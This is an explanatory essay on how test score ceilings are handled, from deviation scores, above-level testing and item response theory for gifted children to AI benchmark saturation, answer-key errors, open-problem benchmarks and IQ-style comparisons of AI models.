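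To recover the lost differences, the researchers obtained the average and standard deviation of the norm group's raw scores at each age, and calculated

deviation score = (raw score − average for age) ÷ standard deviation for age

On one reasoning subtest, for example, ten-year-olds average 24.31 points with a standard deviation of 3.37, so a ten-year-old with 10 points is 4.25 standard deviations below average. The subtest's own scale has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, which makes the child's scaled score −2.75. The same score would be 1 in the ordinary table.

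The researchers then checked the new scores against measures outside the test. After allowing for the ordinary scores, the deviation scores explained a further 3% of the variation in everyday living skills, 6% in vocabulary and 8% in scores on a separate set of visual puzzles. These gains are modest, but they show that the deviation scores captured real differences that were missing from the tables. The Wechsler extension would be more convincing with a similar check.

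The Extended IQ did badly in the same group. Its lower limit is 10, and 36% of the people received exactly that score, although they functioned at a much higher level in daily life. A score of 10 is six standard deviations below average. On the normal curve, that is as rare as a subtest score of 28, yet more than a hundred of the 311 people had it. A nine-year-old boy with autism and a nineteen-year-old man with fragile X syndrome both had an ordinary IQ of 40 and an Extended IQ of 10. The boy scored 61 for everyday skills and the man scored 32, on a scale where 100 is average, and their deviation scores showed different strengths and weaknesses.

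The deviation scores worked better because they require less guesswork. A few hundred people are enough to estimate an average and a standard deviation, and the result is a distance in raw points that does not indicate how rare the score is. The same calculation can separate gifted children who share a subtest score of 19 but have different raw scores. However, it treats every raw point as equal, although getting one more of the hardest questions right may require a larger increase in ability than getting one more easy question right. It also cannot separate two children who both have full marks.

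### Tests built for older people

Above-level testing avoids the item ceiling by giving a child a test meant for older people. According to Hansen (1992), in *Discovering highly gifted students*, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth was doing this in 1916. In the 1920s Terman gave gifted children an achievement test that ran up to the eighth grade, whatever grade they were in. The method became routine after 1971, when the psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe it as a planned 50-year study with more than 6,000 participants.

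Stanley's successors find such children through talent searches, described in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006). Seventh and eighth graders who score in the top 3% on their schools' own tests can take a college entrance exam, usually the SAT. At the time, more than 200,000 children a year did so in the United States. Those who score as well as the average college-bound high school senior can join summer courses that cover a year of algebra or chemistry in three weeks.

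The mathematics part of the SAT is scored from 200 to 800. Before a rescaling in the 1990s, a child who scored 500 by the age of 13 was in the top 0.5%, and one who scored 700 was in the top 0.01%. Both children would have got nearly full marks on a seventh-grade test. Their SAT scores differed by 200 points because the SAT had questions that only the second child could answer.

The advantage of above-level testing disappears as the children grow up. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes 563 members of the study who took the SAT by age 13, along with a spatial test made for high school seniors. At 17 or 18, the age the tests are made for, essentially all of them would have scored near the top. Some of the most gifted reach the SAT's limit before 13. Above-level testing therefore depends on the child being younger than the people the test is meant for, and it can't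 measure someone who already scores at the top of the hardest test available.

### What became of the top 1%

If the extra spread in scores on a harder test were only noise, it would not predict anything. Lubinski and Benbow used the long follow-up to test whether it does. They argue that earlier researchers wrongly concluded that ability stops mattering above some threshold, because those researchers used tests with low ceilings or looked at outcomes that most people with high ability achieve. A fair study needs a hard enough test, a large sample, rare achievements to count and enough years for people to achieve them.

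They took more than 2,300 people from the top 1% and split them into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13. Over 25 years later, the top quarter had done better than the bottom quarter on every outcome they counted. RIOT IQ's *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (2025), an article from a company that sells an IQ test, gives the ratios between the two quarters:

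| Outcome | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Doctorate | 3.56 |
| Patent | 3.01 |
| Income in the top 5% | 2.31 |
| Scholarly or literary publication | 4.55 to 4.97 |

The article presents these figures as how many times "more likely" the top quarter was to succeed, but they are odds ratios, which are somewhat larger than ratios of probabilities. In the top quarter, 13.2% had at least one patent, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter. The top quarter was therefore 2.75 times as likely to have one, though about 87% of its members had none.

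Education explains only part of the difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and grouped them by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. In all three groups, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at age 13.

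The 2006 study looked further up, at 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before they were 13. At about 34, just over half of them had a doctorate, compared with 28% of men and 24% of women in the study's earlier groups from the top 1%. The researchers also compared them with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American science, mathematics and engineering programmes:

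| | Top 1 in 10,000 at age 13 | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (men) | 51.7% | 79.7% |
| Doctorate (women) | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| At least one patent | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| Medical degree, income of $100,000 or more, or tenure-track post at a top-50 university | 43.2% | 29.6% |

The graduate students were about 24 and well on the way to a doctorate when they entered the study, and they had chosen fields in which patents are common. The former child prodigies were selected by one exam in early adolescence, yet their careers were comparable. The combined measure in the last row favours the former prodigies partly because fewer of the graduate students aimed for medicine or high salaries.

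Later results are less clear-cut. In a follow-up that Lubinski and Benbow report, 44% of 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000 had doctorates, as did 37% of 259 similar people from a separate search at Duke University. Of the first group, 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university, compared with 4.3% of the Duke group. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* gives 4.1% for the study's ordinary top-1% groups. The Duke figure is hardly higher, although the comparison is unfair to the two younger groups, who had had less time to get tenure.

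A high score at 12 can also bring a child new opportunities. The children who did well were invited to fast-paced courses, and Lubinski and Benbow report that children who moved through school faster went on to produce more scientific work. Some of the difference between the quarters may therefore come from the opportunities that followed the score. Still, a meaningless score seems unlikely to have led to such consistent differences 25 years later, even among people with the same level of degree. The harder test gave an informative ranking of children whom ordinary tests would have left tied.

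Lubinski and Benbow also claim that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%, but that fraction depends on the scale. On a deviation IQ scale from 40 to 160, the top 1% begins at 135 and covers about a fifth of the range. It covers a third only if the scale continues to about 183, where scores depend on extrapolation. Researchers can use careers to confirm that one child was ahead of another, but not to determine by how many points.

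*Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025) recommends that schools also use harder tests to decide what level of work a child needs, drawing on what universities have learned from 50 years of talent searches.

### Questions and people on one scale

A score of 600 on the SAT and full marks on a seventh-grade test are hard to compare, because the two tests have different questions. Item response theory gets round this with its single scale for ability and difficulty. In the simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the probability P that a person answers a question correctly is

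P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units, and 98% at four. It depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so a strong person on a hard question has the same chance as a weaker person on a question that is easier by the same amount.

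Some questions separate people more sharply than others. A more general version gives each question a slope:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When the slope is 2, a person whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly. If the slope is near zero, ability hardly affects the answer, so the question is of little use.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of a person's ability is the value that makes their answers most probable. If a person gets nine out of ten questions of difficulty 0 right, the estimate is the ability that gives a 90% chance of answering each one correctly, which is about 2.2.

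Now suppose the person gets all ten right. At an ability of 2, the chance of a perfect score is 28%. At 4 it is 83%, at 6 it is 98%, and at 8 it is 99.7%. The chance keeps rising with ability, so a perfect score gives a rough lower limit on ability but no upper limit, and the estimate has no finite value. This holds for any number of questions of any difficulty, in both the Rasch model and the version with positive slopes.

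A common solution is to assume, before seeing the answers, which abilities are plausible. Statisticians call this assumption a prior. A Bayesian estimate combines the prior with the answers, so it always gives a finite number. If abilities in the population follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after ten correct answers is about 1.6. If the standard deviation is 2, the estimate is about 2.6. The answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed spread of abilities.

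More questions of the same difficulty do not close the gap between the two estimates. After 100 correct answers out of 100, the two priors give estimates of about 3.4 and 4.5, which are both higher than before but still more than a unit apart. Closing the gap requires questions that the person might get wrong.

### The error in a high score

People who miss a question or two do get a finite estimate, but it may be very imprecise. In the Rasch model, each question contributes information equal to P × (1 − P), where P is the person's chance of answering correctly. This is largest, at 0.25, when P is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the question becomes too easy or too hard for the person. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

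A hundred questions that exactly match a person's ability give a total information of 100 × 0.25 = 25 and a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2. If the same hundred questions are four units too easy, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 98.2% and each question contributes only 0.0177. The total is then 1.77, and the standard error is about 0.75.

| How far the questions lie below the person's ability | Chance of a correct answer | Standard error with 100 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
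|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 1,415 |

Questions that are one unit too easy reduce precision only slightly. When they are four units too easy, the test needs about fourteen times as many questions to be as precise as one matched to the person's level. The standard error of 0.75 also understates the uncertainty, because about one person in six at that level would answer all 100 questions correctly and have no finite estimate.

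Under the Rasch model, two people whose abilities are four and five units above the difficulty of the questions would miss, on average, 1.8 and 0.7 questions in a hundred. If both also misread one question in a hundred, these slips would account for more than half of the stronger person's mistakes. The model doesn't account for carelessness, so a slip on an easy question lowers its estimate of the person's ability. Some versions of item response theory allow for slips by capping the chance of a correct answer below 100%, but then easy questions provide even less information about the person's ability.

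### Change-sensitive scores

The fifth Stanford-Binet includes a scale of this kind alongside the IQ. Its change-sensitive scores are based on the Rasch model, with the average ten-year-old at 500 and most people between about 420 and 530. Ten points equal about 1.1 units in the Rasch formula, so someone scoring ten points above a task's level has a 75% chance of passing it, and someone twenty points above has a 90% chance.

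Ruf reprints a table that links these scores to ages and tasks. A score of 470 is average for a five-year-old, and a typical task at that level is defining the word for a common fruit. A typical task at 500 is spotting an error in the position of the continents, and at 530 it is defining a difficult word. Unlike an IQ, the score rises as a child learns, even if every classmate learns as much.

The table also shows that growth slows with age. The average score rises 30 points between the ages of five and ten, but only another 10 by the age of sixteen. Many able teenagers have no age equivalent because no age group performs at their level on average, but they can still be given a change-sensitive score, which doesn't require such a group.

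Two of Ruf's cases, Joseph and Albert, show how much the choice of scale matters. Both are five and a half:

| | Joseph | Albert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation IQ | 145 | 132 | 13 |
| Change-sensitive score | 497 | 490 | 7 |
| Age equivalent | 9 years 2 months | 7 years 8 months | 1 year 6 months |
| Age equivalent ÷ actual age × 100 | 167 | 139 | 28 |

The last row is an old-style ratio IQ, calculated from the new test. Joseph's lead over Albert more than doubles, from 13 points to 28, although the test results are the same. On the change-sensitive scale, the lead means that Joseph has about a 68% chance of passing a task that Albert passes half the time. An examiner could check this prediction by giving both boys a set of tasks at that level.

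These scores are limited by the questions they are based on. A person who passes every question gets the top score only because the developers chose a number for that result, and scores close to the top have a large standard error.

### Joining an easy test to a hard one

Test builders can also use item response theory to place separate tests on one scale. In vertical scaling, they link tests of different difficulty through shared questions or through people who take both. Schools use this to follow pupils from grade to grade, since a ten-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't sensibly take the same mathematics test.

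Suppose the tests for these two ages share eight questions. The average difficulty of those questions is 1.5 on the younger children's scale and −1 on the older children's scale, where most of the other questions are harder. Because the shared questions are the same, the scales must differ by 2.5 units. Adding 2.5 to every result on the older children's test puts it on the younger children's scale, so a fourteen-year-old's ability of 0.5 becomes 3. The test builder can also find this difference from people who take both tests, because their abilities should agree once the scales are aligned. If the scales have units of different sizes, the test builder has to stretch one of them as well as shift it.

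The method assumes that the shared questions are equally difficult for both groups, relative to the rest of what the tests measure. This assumption often fails for school subjects. A fractions problem may be a puzzle for children who have never studied fractions but routine for children who practised them last year. The content also changes as tests get harder, for example from arithmetic to algebra, so a distance on the joint scale may partly reflect a change of subject.

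Errors accumulate along a chain of tests. If each link between neighbouring grades has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, five links have a combined standard error of about 0.22. That may be acceptable for tracking the average progress of a large school district, but the combined error can be larger if the links share a source of error, such as a question that becomes familiar with age, because their errors can then all go in the same direction.

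Neighbouring tests also have to overlap in difficulty. If everyone who can answer at least one question on the harder test gets full marks on the easier one, the easier test gives no finite estimate of their ability. The test builder then can't use their results to put the two tests on the same scale, and needs a third test of intermediate difficulty to connect them.

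## What happens when AI systems reach the top of a benchmark, and where can harder items come from?

Once the best AI systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is better, and its makers need harder items. When a child reached the top of a test, psychologists could use one designed for an older age group, but AI developers have no such test, so somebody has to write the harder items. The systems may soon know the subject better than those writers.

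### What counts as saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems attainable. A benchmark that meets only the first condition is stagnated. If the five best systems all score about 40%, for example, they may be failing the same kind of question, and a new system design could put one of them ahead. The paper gives the first ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of a plateau that ended this way.

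A test can still distinguish between AI systems that have all passed human level. For example, experts might average 70% while the five best systems score between 75% and 95%. This is one reason Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of the definition. Another is that human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured.

How close is too close? GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. For a system that answers a share s of n questions correctly,

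standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

This gives standard errors of about 1.2 percentage points for a score of 97% and 1.0 for a score of 98%. The standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.6 points. The two systems are one point apart (194 correct answers against 192), which is less than one standard error. Researchers usually want about two before they call a difference real.

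Comparing the systems item by item can be more precise because both answer the same questions, but it doesn't help much here. Even if the higher-scoring system got everything right that the other did, plus two more questions, the lead could easily be chance, because when two equally good systems differ on two questions, one of them gets both right half the time. By the formula above, a tester would need about 1,900 questions to tell 97% from 98% with the usual confidence.

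### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues turned the first condition into an index and applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks. They take the scores of the five best systems on each benchmark and calculate

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five systems are tied and falls to about 0.02 if the best and the fifth are two standard errors apart. It was 0.7 or higher, which counts as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

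These counts depend on a choice in the formula. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers replace the number of questions with its square root, so they treat a test of 198 questions as if it had 14. If the best system scores 98% on that test and the fifth scores 97%, the index is 0.97, or "very high". With the real number of questions, it is 0.67, or "moderate". When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. With full question counts, fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably count as highly saturated.

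The index also leaves out the second condition, because it uses the best observed score in place of the highest attainable one. A benchmark on which the top systems score 39% and 40% gets a higher index than one on which they score 97% and 98%. Some of the 29 may therefore have stagnated.

The researchers also looked for design choices that keep a benchmark useful for longer. Age and size had the most consistent effects. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same spread of scores when there are more questions.

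Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either, and that comparison is more reliable because it has about 30 benchmarks on each side. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones mainly because they were newer.

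Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This is the most useful finding for anyone planning to write harder questions, but the study's examples include ARC-AGI, whose third test lasted about six months.

Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as bad in itself. If a test covers a skill properly and every leading system passes it, the systems have probably learned the skill. Saturation becomes a problem when people read a tie at the top as proof that the systems are equally good or have nothing left to learn.

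### Why the real maximum is below 100%

A system that knows every answer can still lose points, because some questions are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts these questions into three kinds. Some have more than one reasonable reading, some have a wrong answer in the key, and some cause errors in the grading program, which can reject a correct answer because of its format. Programming tests have a similar fault when they reject code that works.

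*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that about 6.7% of the answers in the key to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, are wrong. A system that always gave the true answer would score about 93%. One that scored 97% would have to match the key on more than half of the questions where the key is wrong. This might happen because it guessed, because it made the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, or because the key was in its training data.

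Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used item response theory to flag doubtful benchmark labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. One leading reward model, an AI system that rates other systems' answers, matched the wrong labels suspiciously often, 78% of the time compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel also traced how errors spread between benchmarks, since benchmark makers often build new tests from old ones and copy the mistakes.

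Correcting an answer key is slow, and the people who do it make mistakes too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares two corrected versions of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. The versions share 100 questions, and their answers differ on one, where an expert had accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Harder questions tend to make this worse, because fewer people can check them. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, in four tiers that run from undergraduate to research level. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version came out in June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected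 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board, while the ranking of the systems stayed similar. The old key had marked correct answers wrong, so the earlier scores understated what AI could do in mathematics. Part of the apparent ceiling came from clerical and mathematical errors in the test, which the testers needed AI's help to find.

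### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 shows how soon AI systems may reach the top of a new test. The system plays small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the system needs. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

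When the test came out in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also quotes a researcher who had already declared the test dead and was looking forward to the next one.

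On the standard setup, the system carries only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the system's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of these two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

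| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard setup, the scores span 45 points and mostly fall in the expected order. On the adapted setup, they are within about three points of each other, and "high" scores above "max". Both columns use the same games, so whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the test conditions as well as the items.

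ARC Prize reports scores from both the standard and the adapted setup. It uses the standard setup to compare systems from different companies on equal terms, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, who keep their train of thought from one move to the next. On that setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Systems can still improve their scores on the standard setup, but those scores partly reflect how well a system takes notes.

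*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest for the older ARC-AGI-2 also rose toward the maximum, from 24% to 91% in a year.

### Questions written by experts

Talent searches gave twelve-year-olds a harder test that already existed, the SAT. Thousands of teenagers had tried its questions, and few people doubted its answer key.

For a while, human experts could stand in for the older age group. Benchmark makers went from school questions to university questions and then to research questions, each time asking people who knew more. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presented a test on which leading models still scored low. Specialists in many subjects wrote its questions, which then went through several rounds of review. But there is no more advanced group to ask after the best living experts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of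 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the research-level part. The corrected tier has 43 problems, so the model missed about one.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the economics of this with a simple model. The usefulness of an item is

usefulness = f(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The factor f works like the information that a question contributes in the Rasch model, and is largest when the item's difficulty matches the capability of the best systems. Exposure runs from 0 for a fresh item to 1 for one that developers or their systems already know. As systems improve, only the hardest items remain useful, so people have to keep writing harder ones.

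Esposito and Zhang conclude that replacing saturated benchmarks gets more expensive at an increasing rate. This follows directly from their assumption that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last. The assumption is plausible, because few people can write research-level problems and those who can have other work to do. They add that a benchmark maker captures only part of the benefit of a good test, so private companies will spend too little on it. FrontierMath fits this description to some extent. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, paid for its original four tiers.

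Besides writing the questions, testers who want to know how people do on the same tasks have to pay people to try them. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and participants attempted about nine games per session. If each of the 500 came once, the total was between $57,500 and about $80,000, depending on how many games they completed. ARC Prize could keep the price down because the games are short and require no training. Running GPT-6 Astra through both setups at all six levels of effort cost far more, about $360,000.

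If a test has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and two specialists try each one, the work takes 3,200 hours. At $200 an hour, that costs $640,000, not including pay for writing the tasks and checking the answers. Ten specialists working full time would need eight weeks, and finding them could take longer. Testers face such costs when they use long tasks to express AI ability in human working time. If systems can go from under 1% to nearly 100% on a new test in six months, a test that takes a year to build may be saturated before it is released.

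### Renewing the test

Benchmark makers could instead keep replacing questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, rotating sets of hidden questions, and a rule for when to retire a benchmark. Some testers already work this way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers results on second versions of tests and on "hard subsets" containing only the difficult items. The top three models scored 79, 78 and 75 on Artificial Analysis' own robotics test, and the company was already adding harder tasks.

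Fresh questions help against memorisation because a system can't have seen them in training. But if they are as easy as the old ones, the best systems will get them right too. Selecting a hard subset of the existing questions raises the average difficulty, but only up to that of the hardest questions already in the test. To raise the item ceiling, the makers still need new questions that the best systems might fail, so they again have to look for experts.

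Renewing a benchmark also makes progress harder to track. A score of 60% on the new version of a test can't be compared with 60% on the old one, and the FrontierMath correction raised scores without any system having improved. This is a particular problem for governments. Akhtar and Reuel point out that regulators need stable measuring tools, but that official lists of benchmarks are hard to update as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

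### Problems that nobody has solved

Some problems can go on a test before any human has solved them, because checking a proposed answer is far easier than finding one, and a computer can do the checking. With an ordinary exam question, the tester has to know the answer.

One example is the Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A short program can check a grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Mathematicians had searched for one for decades without success. In August 2026, a team of three people and Anthropic's AI model Claude reported a solution.

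The problem belongs to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection from Epoch AI that grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs per problem, and a mathematician must confirm any solution the verifier accepts before it counts in the main results.

The verifier in such a test doesn't contain the answer, so nobody can leak the answer and no system can have memorised it. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and so far OpenAI is the only buyer. A company could ruin an ordinary benchmark by practising on its grading program, but if these verifiers work properly, a system can pass only by producing a solution, however much it practises.

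Verifiers for open problems can be flawed, much as an ordinary test can have a wrong answer key. Epoch AI dropped two problems because their verifiers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It dropped a third because it was no longer confident that the required example was small enough for the verifier to check.

Many theorems need a proof, which can't be checked by inspecting a grid of numbers. For these, testers can require a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents such a benchmark, made up of 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered important and difficult from the 652 still open. A system passes a problem if it proves or disproves the statement in Lean within 72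 hours, using at most $300 of computing.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, each for more than $300, so its score of 3% partly reflects the spending limit. But spending more did not help much beyond that. The 172 attempts to solve most of the remaining problems all failed, and the whole effort cost over $220,000.

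Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers scores. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A system might find the idea for a proof but run out of budget while writing it in Lean.

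### What open problems leave out

An ordinary test has questions of varied difficulty, so systems of different ability get different scores. When the Erdős benchmark came out, four of the five models scored zero. The best model led the others by 2.9 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, so the benchmark was already stagnated by the definition of Akhtar and colleagues. The other four models may differ a great deal in mathematical ability, but they all got the same score on this test.

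Nobody can properly measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem in advance. In item response theory, testers estimate a question's difficulty from who gets it right and who gets it wrong. If everyone gets it wrong, their answers set no upper limit on its difficulty, just as a perfect score sets no upper limit on ability. A problem may also be unsolved because few people have tried it. When AI systems began to solve Erdős problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* noted that it was hard to tell how much effort mathematicians had already put into them. Epoch AI therefore asks mathematicians how significant a solution would be, but a problem's significance doesn't always match its difficulty.

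Their opinions can also change after the fact. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* celebrated a solution to a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. That may be fair, but a benchmark that drops items after AI has solved them will make AI look weaker than it is.

Mathematicians often work with AI, so it can be unclear who solved a problem. Epoch AI at first counted a problem as solved by AI only if the system had worked alone. It provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix. It listed another problem, about a structure called the Mathieu group M23, as solved by humans, because one of the people involved said it was practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would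 probably not have solved without AI.

Each problem also stops being useful for comparing later systems once its solution is published, because they may learn the solution in training. Testers then have to exclude the problem, so the remaining set is smaller and contains only problems that earlier systems could not solve.

The largest gap is in what the problems cover. Erdős's interests covered only part of mathematics. Outside mathematics, much valuable work, such as advising a patient or deciding which research project to fund, has no answer that a program can check. Testers can ask people to judge such work, as Artificial Analysis does for interactive 3D scenes, but then the score depends on what the judges can recognise as better.

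Solving an open problem may also be weak evidence of other skills. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3. The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but on the standard setup it struggled with puzzle games that ordinary people could finish.

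## Which population could an AI system be compared with?

An IQ would give one familiar number for an AI system that is hard to sum up, such as one that settles a longstanding conjecture about networks but struggles with simple puzzle games. A deviation IQ depends on its norm group, so someone has to choose who belongs to it. Testers have compared AI systems with people in general, with people who have a particular skill, and with other AI systems.

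### People in general

The simplest approach is to give a chatbot a test made for people. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes doing this. The vocabulary subtest gives one point for defining a gadget as "a thing like my phone" and two for defining it as a small tool for a specific task. ChatGPT's definitions went beyond what the manual required, and it got the maximum score on two other verbal subtests.

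The most widely reported scores now come from Tracking AI, a website run by Maxim Lott. Lott began with puzzles published online by Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. OpenAI's o1 solved 25 of the 35, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Since a model may have seen public puzzles in training, Lott also made a set he keeps offline. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test but 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. On the normal curve, about one person in 120 scores above 136, and about one in seven scores above 116.

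The latest offline results are from July 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136, ahead of Claude 5 Fable at 130. No model had scored above 130 on that test before. On the public puzzles, two models had already tied at 145, exactly three standard deviations above average. Scoring tables commonly end there, so the tie may reflect a score ceiling.

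A newer website, AI IQ, estimates models' IQs from AI benchmarks instead of an IQ test. Its creator, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, converts each model's results on 12 benchmarks to IQs with curves calibrated by hand, then averages them over four areas of reasoning. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* puts GPT-5.5 near 136 on this scale in May 2026. The site shows the shape of its curves but not the data behind them, so readers can't tell what share of people, if any, Shea had in mind for a given score.

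Three OpenAI models have scored about 136: o3 on public puzzles, GPT-5.5 on Shea's curves, and GPT-5.6 on offline puzzles. These similar scores don't show that the models are equally able.

### Do the puzzles measure the same thing?

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few short puzzles because people who do well on them tend to do well on many other mental tasks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, argue that nobody can assume this of a machine. Their main example is a program from 2003 that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It was written for an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, and it had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It compared number series with a few standard patterns, used the list to find missing prefixes and suffixes, and got the credit expected from random guessing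 on every other kind of question.

One of the patterns the program could recognise was 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each step is the sum of the two steps before it, so the next number is 32. A person who works that out can probably also follow an argument or plan a journey, but the program could do neither.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that the tasks that best reveal general ability in people may not do so in machines. Among people, skill at completing a series is closely related to general ability, and skill at arithmetic less so, but simple programs can do both. Skill at reading distorted letters is probably a poor measure of a person's intelligence, yet websites used the task for years to keep programs out. Testers could build an IQ test from puzzles that machines fail, but it would mainly measure how people differ from current machines, and the testers would have to replace the puzzles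 every year.

This objection is weaker now than it was in 2012. GPT-5.6 is a general-purpose system that nobody designed to complete number series, and developers use it to build working software. But testers still have to check how well a puzzle score predicts anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 136 supposedly put it ahead of 99% of people, yet it did badly on ARC-AGI-3.

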